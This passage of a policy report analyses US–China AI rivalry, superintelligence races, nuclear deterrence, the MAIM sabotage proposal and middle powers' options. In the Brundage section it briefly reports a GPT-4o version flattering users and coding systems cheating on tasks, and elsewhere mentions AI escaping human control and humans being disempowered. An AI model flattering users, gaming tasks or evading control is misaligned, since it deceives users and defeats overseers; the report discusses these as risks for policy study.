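|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Cooperation on supply chains and economic security |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Pro-growth policies instead of strict AI regulation |
| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement | July 2026 | 29 | A permanent body in Shanghai for cooperation and global governance |
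| San Francisco Declaration (Pax Silica) | November 2026 | 10 | A common understanding of what to protect, and five proposed working groups |

Neither grouping resembles a Cold War alliance. Pax Silica does not appear to bind its members as a treaty would, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. The Shanghai agreement has a firmer legal form, and Stan (2026) calls it a treaty in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. But its stated aims are broad, such as making AI safe, fair and beneficial, and include no promise of chips, money or military help.

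Support for Pax Silica also shrinks as the commitments become more specific. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, which commits its signatories to protecting sensitive technologies together. Besides the United States, only Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain signed it. Taiwan and the Netherlands, where ASML makes its lithography machines, did not. Taiwan supports Pax Silica but has not signed the original declaration either.

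Singapore signed on 15 November and appeared the next day on the list of countries that need American licences for advanced chips. Washington evidently wants Singapore as a partner but does not trust the companies there to keep chips away from China. If Washington treats partners much like everyone else, they have less reason to turn down Chinese offers.

Some countries deal with both sides. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, a founder of the Chinese organisation, as a member of Pax Silica. Indonesia joined the Chinese organisation and reportedly has separate arrangements with American partners. Gallo and colleagues found that India and Singapore, which both signed in San Francisco, had been moving towards China and away from the United States in AI research up to 2021.

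Pax Silica is the more substantial of the two as external balancing because its members make things the United States needs. None of the Chinese organisation's other founders named above makes leading AI chips or the machines that produce them. The organisation could still bring China diplomatic support and influence over AI rules in countries that buy Chinese technology.

American dependence on partners also weakens part of Waltz's case for a two-power system. He thought superpowers could withstand the loss of any ally, but that is hard to argue about the United States and Taiwan while American AI depends on TSMC. A rivalry between two AI powers may therefore be more prone than the Cold War was to crises over a single partner.

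### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The United States and China clearly compete over AI, but Rendall and colleagues, like Ó hÉigeartaigh, doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they think only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence.

They also share his suspicion of the American technology industry, which they compare to earlier groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit. This is a reason to check the industry's claims, but a warning can be true even if a company profits from it.

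China's policies offer some support for their view. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, with a target of more than 70 percent adoption in key areas by 2027. Officials also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip that summer. A government rushing to reach superintelligence would probably have wanted every chip it could get, though one preparing for a longer race might put domestic chipmakers first.

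The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. DeepSeek's founder also aims to build AGI. There are also some signs of state protection. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States.

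This evidence shows that some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence and that Beijing considers their knowledge valuable, but not that the state has made superintelligence a national goal or pooled its chips to reach it. Public behaviour cannot rule out a secret project, but one large enough to overtake the American companies would need far more chips than China is known to have. Rendall and colleagues are probably right about the Chinese government for now, though their claim is harder to defend if it includes Chinese companies.

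They also argue that Washington has not raced consistently, citing its decision to allow H200 sales. The November rule and Nvidia's halt have since weakened that evidence. If Beijing takes them as proof that the United States is racing, it may decide to race too, the outcome Rendall and colleagues fear.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating the competition as a single race. In their edited volume, Kreps and colleagues note that Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND count five races between the United States and China alone. A country can lead in one and trail in another. China, for example, leads in electricity supply but trails in chips. Having several races should make a duopoly more stable, because neither side is likely to lose all of them at once. This would change if one race decided the rest, as believers in automated AI research expect.

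### Kreps's case for moving quickly

Kreps argues that a fast, transparent race to AGI could be safer than a slow, secretive one. In her view, states miscalculate because they are uncertain about each other, not because they have powerful technology. The most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when everyone expects a breakthrough but nobody knows how close a rival is. Shortening this period would leave fewer chances for a fatal mistake.

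Kreps also expects AGI itself to reduce misunderstanding. A government could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade, for example, or what sanctions would do to its own economy. States and companies would build separate simulation systems but agree on how to test them and present their results. She does not expect them to reveal their code, but assumes they can follow each other's progress through published test results, compute tracking and data centres' electricity use.

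Her main historical example is the early nuclear period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But the bomb already existed throughout those years, and the Cuban crisis came 13 years after the first Soviet test. The example supports her claim that uncertainty is dangerous but not her claim that reaching the technology sooner would end that uncertainty. AI might also keep improving after AGI, leaving each side just as uncertain about the other's next system.

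Kreps's argument also requires speed and transparency together. She acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, which would prolong the ambiguity she wants to shorten. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, though, openness makes highly decisive races more dangerous.

### Brundage's case that speed invites disaster

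Brundage sees the speed of competition as the danger, because it tempts developers to test less than they should. He points to leading AI companies' published safety reports, which describe outside testing that lasted between a few days and a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies sometimes held models back for many months. In 2025, the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did.

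Brundage acknowledges that better testing methods could explain some of the change. But he argues that companies would then be fixing more known problems before release, whereas OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding systems still cheated on their tasks. These examples don't show how much testing has worsened, because they aren't a count of problems over time.

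He expects the same pressures to reach armed forces as they adopt AI, and describes several crises that could follow. In one, a "flash war" (named after the American stock market's 2010 "flash crash"), automated systems on each side respond to each other so quickly that they do serious damage before anyone can intervene. In another, a state attacks because it thinks its rival is about to disable its nuclear deterrent. He also fears terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control.

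Most of his evidence of corner-cutting concerns companies competing for customers. OpenAI would still compete with Anthropic and Google even if China stopped competing, so better relations between Washington and Beijing would remove only part of the pressure to cut corners. This doesn't refute his argument, because a system rushed for any reason can cause an international crisis. But it means an agreement between the two governments would have to change how their companies behave.

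Brundage and Kreps also disagree about how soon AGI will arrive. Kreps assumed in 2025 that it was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to right, there is no long period of ambiguity to shorten, and going faster would mainly reduce the time for testing. Kreps's argument is stronger if AGI is decades away, though even then careful testing would not have to delay it much.

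### Brands and the case for American dominance

Hal Brands, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, writes in *Geopolitics of AI*, a 2026 book he edited, that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage". According to a review by Alnajar, he also warns that Cold War ideas of stability "conceal strategic traps". Brands would welcome a steady gap only if the United States were ahead, and he would see parity as a danger.

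In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more detailed case for an American lead. He argued that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down when safety required it. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, while China would accept common safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. That year Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also hoped that democracies could turn superiority in AI into a "durable advantage".

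The case depends on whether the lead can last. In Brands's own book, Mark Leonard, director of the European Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that AI will become a commodity, "erasing any first-mover advantage". Alnajar points out that Brands says first movers are "eventually overtaken" but applies this to America's rivals and not to America. The record so far is mixed, since Chinese companies have stayed close behind American ones but have not overtaken them.

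A lead also makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to improve safety. Aschenbrenner's argument resembles the *D*/*e* rule, which assumes that the leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this describes the Trump administration, which has declared global AI dominance a goal but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also warn that a monopoly could help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

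Jacquelyn Schneider, another contributor to Brands's book, finds from experiments and wargames that fear is much less likely than anger or overconfidence to cause a pre-emptive attack. This supports Brands's argument, because a China frightened by American superiority may be less likely to strike than many theories suggest. But a long period of superiority could also raise the risk of war by making American leaders overconfident.

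As Rendall and colleagues observe, Aschenbrenner's plan also seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. Under the plan, China would have to wait until it had clearly lost and then trust American promises that it could no longer enforce. But China would have more bargaining power if it acted earlier, while it could still threaten the American programme.

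## Whether deterrence could keep two AI powers at peace

A Chinese government that expected to lose the AI race would have to weigh an attack on the American programme against the risk of nuclear war. Washington would face the same risk if it attacked first. Fear of nuclear retaliation may therefore keep a two-power AI rivalry peaceful, as it probably helped to do in the Cold War. Some strategists worry that AI will weaken this fear. Others want each side to also deter the other by threatening its AI projects.

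### How mutual nuclear deterrence works

A state deters an attack by persuading the potential attacker that it would lose more than it would gain. Two nuclear states deter each other if each could absorb a surprise attack and still have enough weapons left to destroy the attacker's cities. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability. States protect it by putting weapons on submarines, trucks and aircraft, which an enemy would have to find and destroy almost simultaneously.

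In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling to explain why nuclear weapons changed international politics. Previously, a state usually had to defeat an army before it could devastate the population behind it. A nuclear state can skip that step, so even a weak one can threaten a strong one's cities. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny, but neither country could invade it safely.

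Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may outbid a stronger opponent. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a state's survival much better than its distant or minor interests, and they don't rule out war. But they would still prevent a country whose economy grew enormously because of AI from conquering a nuclear-armed rival.

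### Whether AI could make a disarming strike or a complete defence possible

AI would end this mutual vulnerability if it allowed one state to destroy all of another's nuclear weapons before launch or intercept them all in flight. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely, even with superintelligence.

His main argument against a disarming strike is that nobody could test it. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as intended on the same day, against an enemy trying to deceive them. An AI system could simulate the strike, but the simulations would rest on assumptions that no one had checked in a real attack. If a state has 200 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 13 percent. At 99.9 percent per launcher, there is still nearly one chance in five that at least one survives, and a single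 submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy several cities.

Countermeasures are also fairly cheap. The defender can add decoys, move its launchers more often or choose their routes by coin toss. No AI system would have the information needed to predict the tosses. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors to locate every weapon may be too hard for any computer.

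Fearon thinks a complete defence would be even harder, because the attacker can change its weapons to get around it. Missiles can alter course unpredictably or travel with decoys, and nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

Researchers at OpenAI are less confident that methods of hiding submarines will keep pace with methods of finding them. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. The world would then get a century of progress in a decade, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and faster research would not necessarily make the oceans transparent.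 But Fearon's argument still faces a difficulty, because a navy needs decades to replace its submarines and its rival might need much less time to improve its sensors.

Fearon would reply that a state can change how it uses its submarines. He passes on a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep some of their submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, respectively, where enemy ships could not reach them. AI can also help a state hide its forces. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), recommends that American forces use AI for deception, among other things, though it covers warfare in general rather than nuclear forces.

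The calculation about 200 launchers assumes that each one survives or fails independently of the others. An attack on the command network could cut off all of them at once, so the network is a more worrying target than the weapons. Fearon proposes isolating it more thoroughly from other networks. He adds that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to physically destroy the weapons in an untested operation before the network recovered.

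He makes a strong case that AI would not make a disarming strike reliable but, as he acknowledges, a weaker case that it would not improve the odds of one succeeding. A state that thought its deterrent was becoming less secure would probably build more weapons or put them on higher alert, and both would create new dangers.

### What leaders believe about a first strike

Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. If Chinese leaders thought that an American system would soon be able to disarm them, Fearon's arguments would help only if those leaders had heard and accepted them. Fearon also thinks that mutual fear could cause a war in an intense crisis, but he concludes that there is little reason to panic about a rival reaching AGI first. Mueller wants governments to plan for the possibility that leaders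 will panic anyway.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to study how frightened leaders might behave. The 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in the territory and declared the territory to be under its rule. In the second, it invaded and readied its nuclear forces.

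The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably temporarily stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. They told some teams that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Some teams were in both situations, and others were in neither. If fear leads to first strikes, the teams that were vulnerable and had no cyber weapon of their own should have been the most likely to strike first.

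| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with the cyber weapon used them in the second. Some teams were vulnerable to the cyber weapon but did not have it. Most of their players said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 48 percent said so in the second. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

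Teams were much more confident about attacking. In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams that had only the cyber weapon used it, as did 92 percent of the teams that had the weapon but were also vulnerable. About 30 percent of the teams without the weapon included it in their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 intended to use a cyber weapon, and 19 of those planned to combine it with other kinds of attack.

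Some of the vulnerable teams planned to let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch, so that a cyberattack could not prevent retaliation. These plans would reassure a frightened government but make accidental war more likely. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

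These results support Schneider's view that overconfidence is more dangerous than fear, but they are less firm than the percentages make them look. Only 9 percent of games in the second scenario involved nuclear weapons, or about ten teams at most, so different decisions by a few teams could have changed the pattern. No opponent responded to the teams' moves, and only 16 percent of players said they had nuclear expertise.

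The players also made decisions in groups. One player reported being overruled and "impeached" as head of state for wanting to use nuclear weapons. Some real leaders have no colleagues who could overrule or remove them. McDermott (2026) argues in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* that authoritarian leaders of new nuclear powers are freer to act on overconfidence and other biases.

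More importantly for AI, the game tested fear in a crisis that both sides might survive. The players did not have to decide what to do about a rival that might permanently dominate them in two years. A government facing such a rival might think waiting was riskier than acting.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, proposes deterring bids for AI dominance as well. Under the arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes such a bid can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through anything from covert interference to physical attack.

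They think rivals would have a reason to do this whether they expected the state to dominate them with a superintelligence or to lose control of it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the great powers are already moving towards such a standoff and want to make it more stable. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rivals can see a bid for dominance before it succeeds.
2. They can disrupt it.
3. They are willing to disrupt it, and the state considering a bid knows this.
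4. No state therefore makes a bid.

#### Seeing a bid in time

Governments already struggle to tell what a rival's data centres are used for, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia.

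Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. If so, no single moment will separate ordinary competition from a bid for dominance.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics by naming a more specific danger, "intelligence recursion", which is the feedback loop in AI research once no humans are involved. They consider it the most plausible route to dominance. Intelligence agencies could look for it, but a laboratory could reduce its researchers' role gradually, and an outsider would find it hard to tell when the research no longer needed them.

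The speed of recursion creates a further problem for MAIM. Fast recursion could produce a decisive lead, but rivals may have only weeks to notice and respond. If recursion is slow, they have more time but less reason to respond, because they could catch up instead.

A limit that states set well in advance would be easier to monitor. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares MAIM with a 2023 proposal by the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, for an international moratorium on frontier AI, which its members would enforce by bombing a rogue data centre if necessary. The moratorium assumes that there is a level of progress that others can detect and stop before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI. MAIM needs a similar level. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to tell each other clearly how they would escalate, but unless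 rivals also agree on the limit, each has to guess what the other will tolerate.

#### Disrupting it

Rehman and colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a good objection to a plan to destroy a whole AI industry, but MAIM requires hitting fewer targets, because a bid for dominance would probably depend on a few of the largest data centres. The harder problem is that sabotage may only delay a project. The targeted state could rebuild, spread its work over more sites or hide it better, and its rival would then have to attack again.

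Sabotage also has to come early enough. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted might use it to block their attack. The threat of sabotage could then encourage a state to hurry or work in secret, the opposite of its purpose.

#### Being willing to act

A threat is credible if carrying it out would be in the interest of the state making it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether one state could gain a decisive advantage from AI. If its rivals share these doubts, they have less reason to risk a war to stop that state. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would be too dangerous for governments to trust a rival with sole control of a superintelligence. Russia, for example, would not rely on American promises to use one peacefully.

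Fearon's argument weakens this reply. If nuclear weapons still protected a state from a superintelligent rival, the rival's success would be a serious loss for the state but would not destroy it. The state might accept that loss rather than attack another nuclear power. Losing control of AI is a different danger, because a second strike would not deter a system that had escaped its makers. The case for MAIM is therefore stronger if governments fear an uncontrolled AI than if they fear only each other, provided they think an attack would prevent the disaster and not just postpone it.

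#### Whether nobody would bid

Even a credible threat may not be enough. Suppose that a state values dominance at 100, that its rivals would stop a bid with probability *m*, and that a failed bid costs it *K*. The bid is worthwhile if:

100 × (1 − *m*) > *m* × *K*

If a failed bid leads only to some damaged data centres, *K* might be 10. Sabotage then deters the bid only if it is at least 91 percent likely to succeed. If failure meant nuclear destruction and *K* were 10,000, a 1 percent chance would be enough. Nuclear deterrence can work even when retaliation is very uncertain because the punishment is so extreme. MAIM's punishment is much milder, so the sabotage has to be far more reliable, unless the state also fears that sabotage will lead to war.

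*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* goes further and claims that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no state would gain by changing only its own. The inequality suggests, more modestly, that mutual restraint can be an equilibrium if sabotage is reliable enough or failure is bad enough. Nobody knows whether either condition holds.

Another problem, Mueller notes, is that a state losing the race may welcome an exchange of sabotage because the leader has more to lose. If the United States is ahead, threatening to retaliate against Chinese AI may not deter China from sabotaging American AI.

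The main differences from nuclear deterrence are these:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side has to see | Whether the other has attacked | Whether the other is close to dominance |
| What triggers a response | A nuclear strike, or a severe threat to vital interests | A stage of AI development that the two sides may judge differently |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's cities, even after a surprise attack | Delays or destroys an AI project, if it comes before the project succeeds |

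Mazarr thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to do so. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while making their own harder to destroy. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that states will consider sabotage whatever they promise, so agreeing on rules for it is safer. On the evidence so far, MAIM is more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a way to keep them at peace.

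### When a state would attack early

Scholars of war since Thucydides have worried about shifts in power, because a declining state has a motive to attack preventively and little reason to trust its rival's promises.

A rough calculation shows what such a state has to consider. Suppose that it would lose something worth 100 if its rival achieved dominance. It thinks this will happen with probability *b* if it does nothing, and that an attack would prevent it with probability *s*. If the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation, is *C*, attacking is worthwhile when:

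100 × *b* × *s* > *C*

If *b* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.5, the attack is worth 10. A secret operation with an expected loss of 5 would look attractive. A bombing campaign with an expected loss of 60 would not, even if the leaders were certain that their rival would otherwise dominate them. This fits Mueller's view that major wars between great powers will remain the easiest to deter, because the losses they would bring are so clear. He worries more about attacks that look small, deniable or unlikely to bring heavy losses, because they could escalate.

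*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND analysis by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would make leaders more likely to attack. Much depends on how powerful they expect AGI to be. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, summarises the analysis as saying that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. According to the newsletter, this creates a dilemma, because explaining to governments how much AI might change the world could also give them a reason to attack.

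Mueller therefore argues that the state that is ahead should avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for it, especially if its rival feels insecure. The US government can control only part of that message, because AI companies have an incentive to make bold claims to investors.

China might also have little interest in attacking. Mueller suggests that it could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy what they learned, and try to put the technology to better use. Chinese leaders may doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Mazarr finds that neither government seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat, and that Chinese experts tend to see the competition as gradual. He wrote before the American chip controls of November 2026, which could have made some of those experts more pessimistic.

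The leading state could also attack to keep its lead. In the inequality, its *b* would be the chance that a rival overtook it. Schneider's results suggest that this case deserves at least as much attention as a desperate attack by the weaker side.

#### Taiwan as a trigger

Even if a war over Taiwan started for reasons unrelated to AI, either side might attack the other's AI industry to put pressure on its government or weaken its forces, as Mueller points out. AI could also change the military balance around the island. Fearon worries that better targeting would help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion, though he thinks dispersed and mobile forces could survive. In the longer run he expects AI to favour the defender, because an invader has to expose itself by crossing open ground or water.

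Taiwan's factories make almost every leading AI chip, which gives China a possible motive for preventive action against them. Stopping production would slow the American AI programme without a direct attack on the United States. It would also hurt China, which Epoch AI considers more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply. But each new American export control reduces what China can buy from those factories, directly or through other countries, and so what it would lose if they closed. Export controls that protect the American lead may therefore weaken one of China's reasons to leave Taiwan alone.

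Even so, attacking the factories would be a poor way to stop an AI breakthrough that was only months away, because the United States would still have the chips it had already installed. An attack makes more sense for a government that expects a long race. Both sides might also bid high for Taiwan in Fearon's nuclear auction, since Beijing regards the island as its own territory and American AI depends on its chips.

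#### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Mueller sorts the ways to prevent such attacks into three groups. One is denial, which means making an attack unlikely to succeed, for example by protecting data centres, spreading them out and keeping spare capacity. Most of these measures have the considerable advantage of threatening nobody. However, they are expensive, and companies may resist anything that slows them down. An attacker can also look for unprotected targets. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour this kind of resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down.

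Punishment means threatening retaliation. It costs less in advance, because the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. It works well against a large, obvious attack but badly against a secret one, because the victim may not know whom to punish. A threat to answer minor sabotage with nuclear weapons would also be hard to believe.

Reassurance means making peace look better than war. The leading state could share some benefits of AI, let its rival see more of its work, or leave its own data centres open to attack as a guarantee of good behaviour. If the United States led, China would need to believe that the guarantee was real and would last. Mueller thinks reassurance may, for now, work better with other countries than between Washington and Beijing, but he warns against assuming that hostility between the two will never ease.

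These approaches can conflict, because a state cannot make its data centres both safe from attack and vulnerable enough to reassure a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. Mueller notes that putting them near civilians would make retaliation more believable, and might therefore discourage an attack. Those civilians would be at risk if deterrence failed. The better location depends on whether the aim is to regulate sabotage or to prevent it altogether.

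### Which arguments need exactly two powers

Fearon's case for nuclear vulnerability does not depend on the number of powers. North Korea's weapons help protect it from the United States, China and South Korea at the same time. But an extra nuclear power can make it harder to plan a secure force. If the United States built more weapons to deter Russia and China together, each might see a force large enough to threaten a disarming strike against it alone.

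*Superintelligence Strategy* presents its plan as one for several powers, any of which could use sabotage to stop a bid for dominance. Yet retaliating for sabotage is easier when there are only two powers, because a victim with many suspects may not know whom to blame. Two rivals could also agree on limits directly, but a third power might ignore those limits. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the historian Francis Gavin's distinction between mutual deterrence among existing rivals and the spread of new military technologies to other states. The distinction applies here because an arrangement that deterred Washington and Beijing could still fail if cheaper AI allowed other states to make a bid.

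Schneider's wargame had two equal states with no active allies, so it cannot show how a third power would affect the players' choices. An ally might have restrained the players or encouraged them to take more risks. When asked how a stronger or weaker opponent would have changed their plans, at least 40 percent of respondents said they would have used more cyber operations. Since China and the United States are unequal in AI, even a two-power crisis between them could be more aggressive than the game.

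The temptation to attack early depends more on there being only two powers. If the United States and China are the only contenders, whichever one cripples the other's AI programme gains the whole advantage. With several contenders, the attacker suffers the losses of the war but shares the benefit with every state that stayed out of it.

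## Competition among many powers

No other state is close to the United States and China in AI. Many powers might compete on similar terms if matching the leaders became much cheaper, or if other states copied the technology, stole it or developed it together. Governments that distrust American and Chinese suppliers would have more reason to try.

### How more states could become AI powers

Suppose a system costs $10 billion to develop this year, and better chips and algorithms cut the cost of matching it by two-thirds every year. Another state could match it for about $1.1 billion after two years and $370 million after three. By then the leaders would have something better, so how much the latecomer gains depends on whether an older system is good enough. North Korea's nuclear weapons are far inferior to America's, but they still help to deter an invasion. Falling costs will create new powers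 if a certain level of AI is likewise enough to threaten any rival's power grid, but most latecomers will remain followers, though better equipped, if the better system always defeats the worse one.

Open-weight models let a state skip most of the training. It can download the weights, train the model further on local data at a small fraction of the original cost, and run it on its own computers. The developer cannot then withdraw the model. In September 2026 the Saudi company Humain unveiled a platform that uses an open model from a Chinese company, according to the Associated Press' *As the U.S. and China Form AI Blocs, Countries Are Increasingly Torn Between Them* (2026). Saudi Arabia also has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips.

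Downloading a model doesn't make a state a great power in AI, because the state still needs chips to run many copies. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, its model would also soon fall behind. A terrorist group, however, might need only one copy. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking and virology would make catastrophic attacks easier. *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, from the South African research programme African Futures and Innovation, adds that the owner of a closed model can usually switch it off, while nobody can switch off every copy of an open one.

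A state could also steal a closed model. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Stealing a model, like downloading one, gives the state only one version, but the state could pass copies to its allies.

States that cannot afford a leading system alone could build one together. Oxford Martin AIGI's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites two European precedents, the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. Airbus shows that pooling can work but can take decades. Europeans founded it in 1970, and it first delivered more aircraft in a year than Boeing in 2003.

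Distrust of suppliers could make governments more willing to pay for such projects. African Futures and Innovation reports that Washington temporarily blocked exports of Anthropic's Mythos model, then relented because it feared losing its narrow lead over China. A foreign government that wanted to use Mythos to find flaws in its networks would have learned that its access depended on American politics. Segal warns that if Washington politicises its relationship with AI companies, foreign partners may come to mistrust American technology.

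### Why followers may fall further behind

Segal thinks middle powers may never catch up if leading models keep needing huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI can also speed up AI research. In *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Ahmed and Chorev (2026) likewise think the gap between middle powers and great powers may grow, but they expect that the leading states will find it hard to turn an AI advantage into dominance because they will still depend on other countries.

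*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) takes the argument further. It makes three main assumptions:

- Governments do not agree on a way to prevent dangerous AI development.
- AI comes to automate the main bottlenecks in AI research, so whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest and its lead can only grow.
- A large enough lead in AI research brings overwhelming military power.

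Under these assumptions, superpowers race to build superintelligence with heavy state support, and the race ends in one of three ways. One superpower may gain a decisive strategic advantage and dominate the world. Humans may lose control of the AI and go extinct or be permanently disempowered. A superpower that sees it is about to lose may attack the leader's programme and start a major war.

Middle powers can do little to prevent any of these outcomes. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by withholding chips or chipmaking machines, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* expects superpowers to build domestic supply chains within "a handful of years". Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but rivals might not believe a threat to use them, because it is hard to say exactly which stage of AI research would justify a nuclear strike and the threat cannot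 be carried out gradually.

The second assumption matters most. Chinese laboratories have stayed about seven months behind American ones partly by copying them, which suggests that leads do not always grow. But nobody has fully automated AI research yet, so this record does not show what would happen afterwards. Copying might still work, or the leader might improve its systems so quickly that each copy would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

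The war outcome requires the losing side to see defeat coming, and MAIM depends on the same condition. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, suggests that China would probably have time to notice and respond if the United States pulled ahead over months or years. Like Fearon, IAPS doubts that even a superintelligence could easily overcome nuclear deterrence. If they are right, the first outcome is also less likely.

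*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes no detailed forecast for a scenario in which AI progress levels off before research is automated. It still predicts trouble for middle powers, because American or Chinese companies might automate much of these countries' economies and leave them with less bargaining power. However, levelling off would give middle powers the best chance of catching up.

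### What middle powers are building

More than 60 countries have published national AI strategies, but only a handful have backed them with dedicated investment in domestic computing, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). The larger programmes under way in 2025 and 2026 include these:

| Country or bloc | Programme | Sum or scale |
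|---|---|---|
| European Union | InvestAI, announced in February 2025 | A target of €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each |
| France | Investment pledges at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 | €109 billion, much of it from foreign investors |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024 | About $1.25 billion over five years |
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE, announced in May 2025 | One gigawatt of computing, on a site planned for five |
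| Saudi Arabia | Humain, launched in May 2025 | Several hundred thousand Nvidia chips planned over five years |
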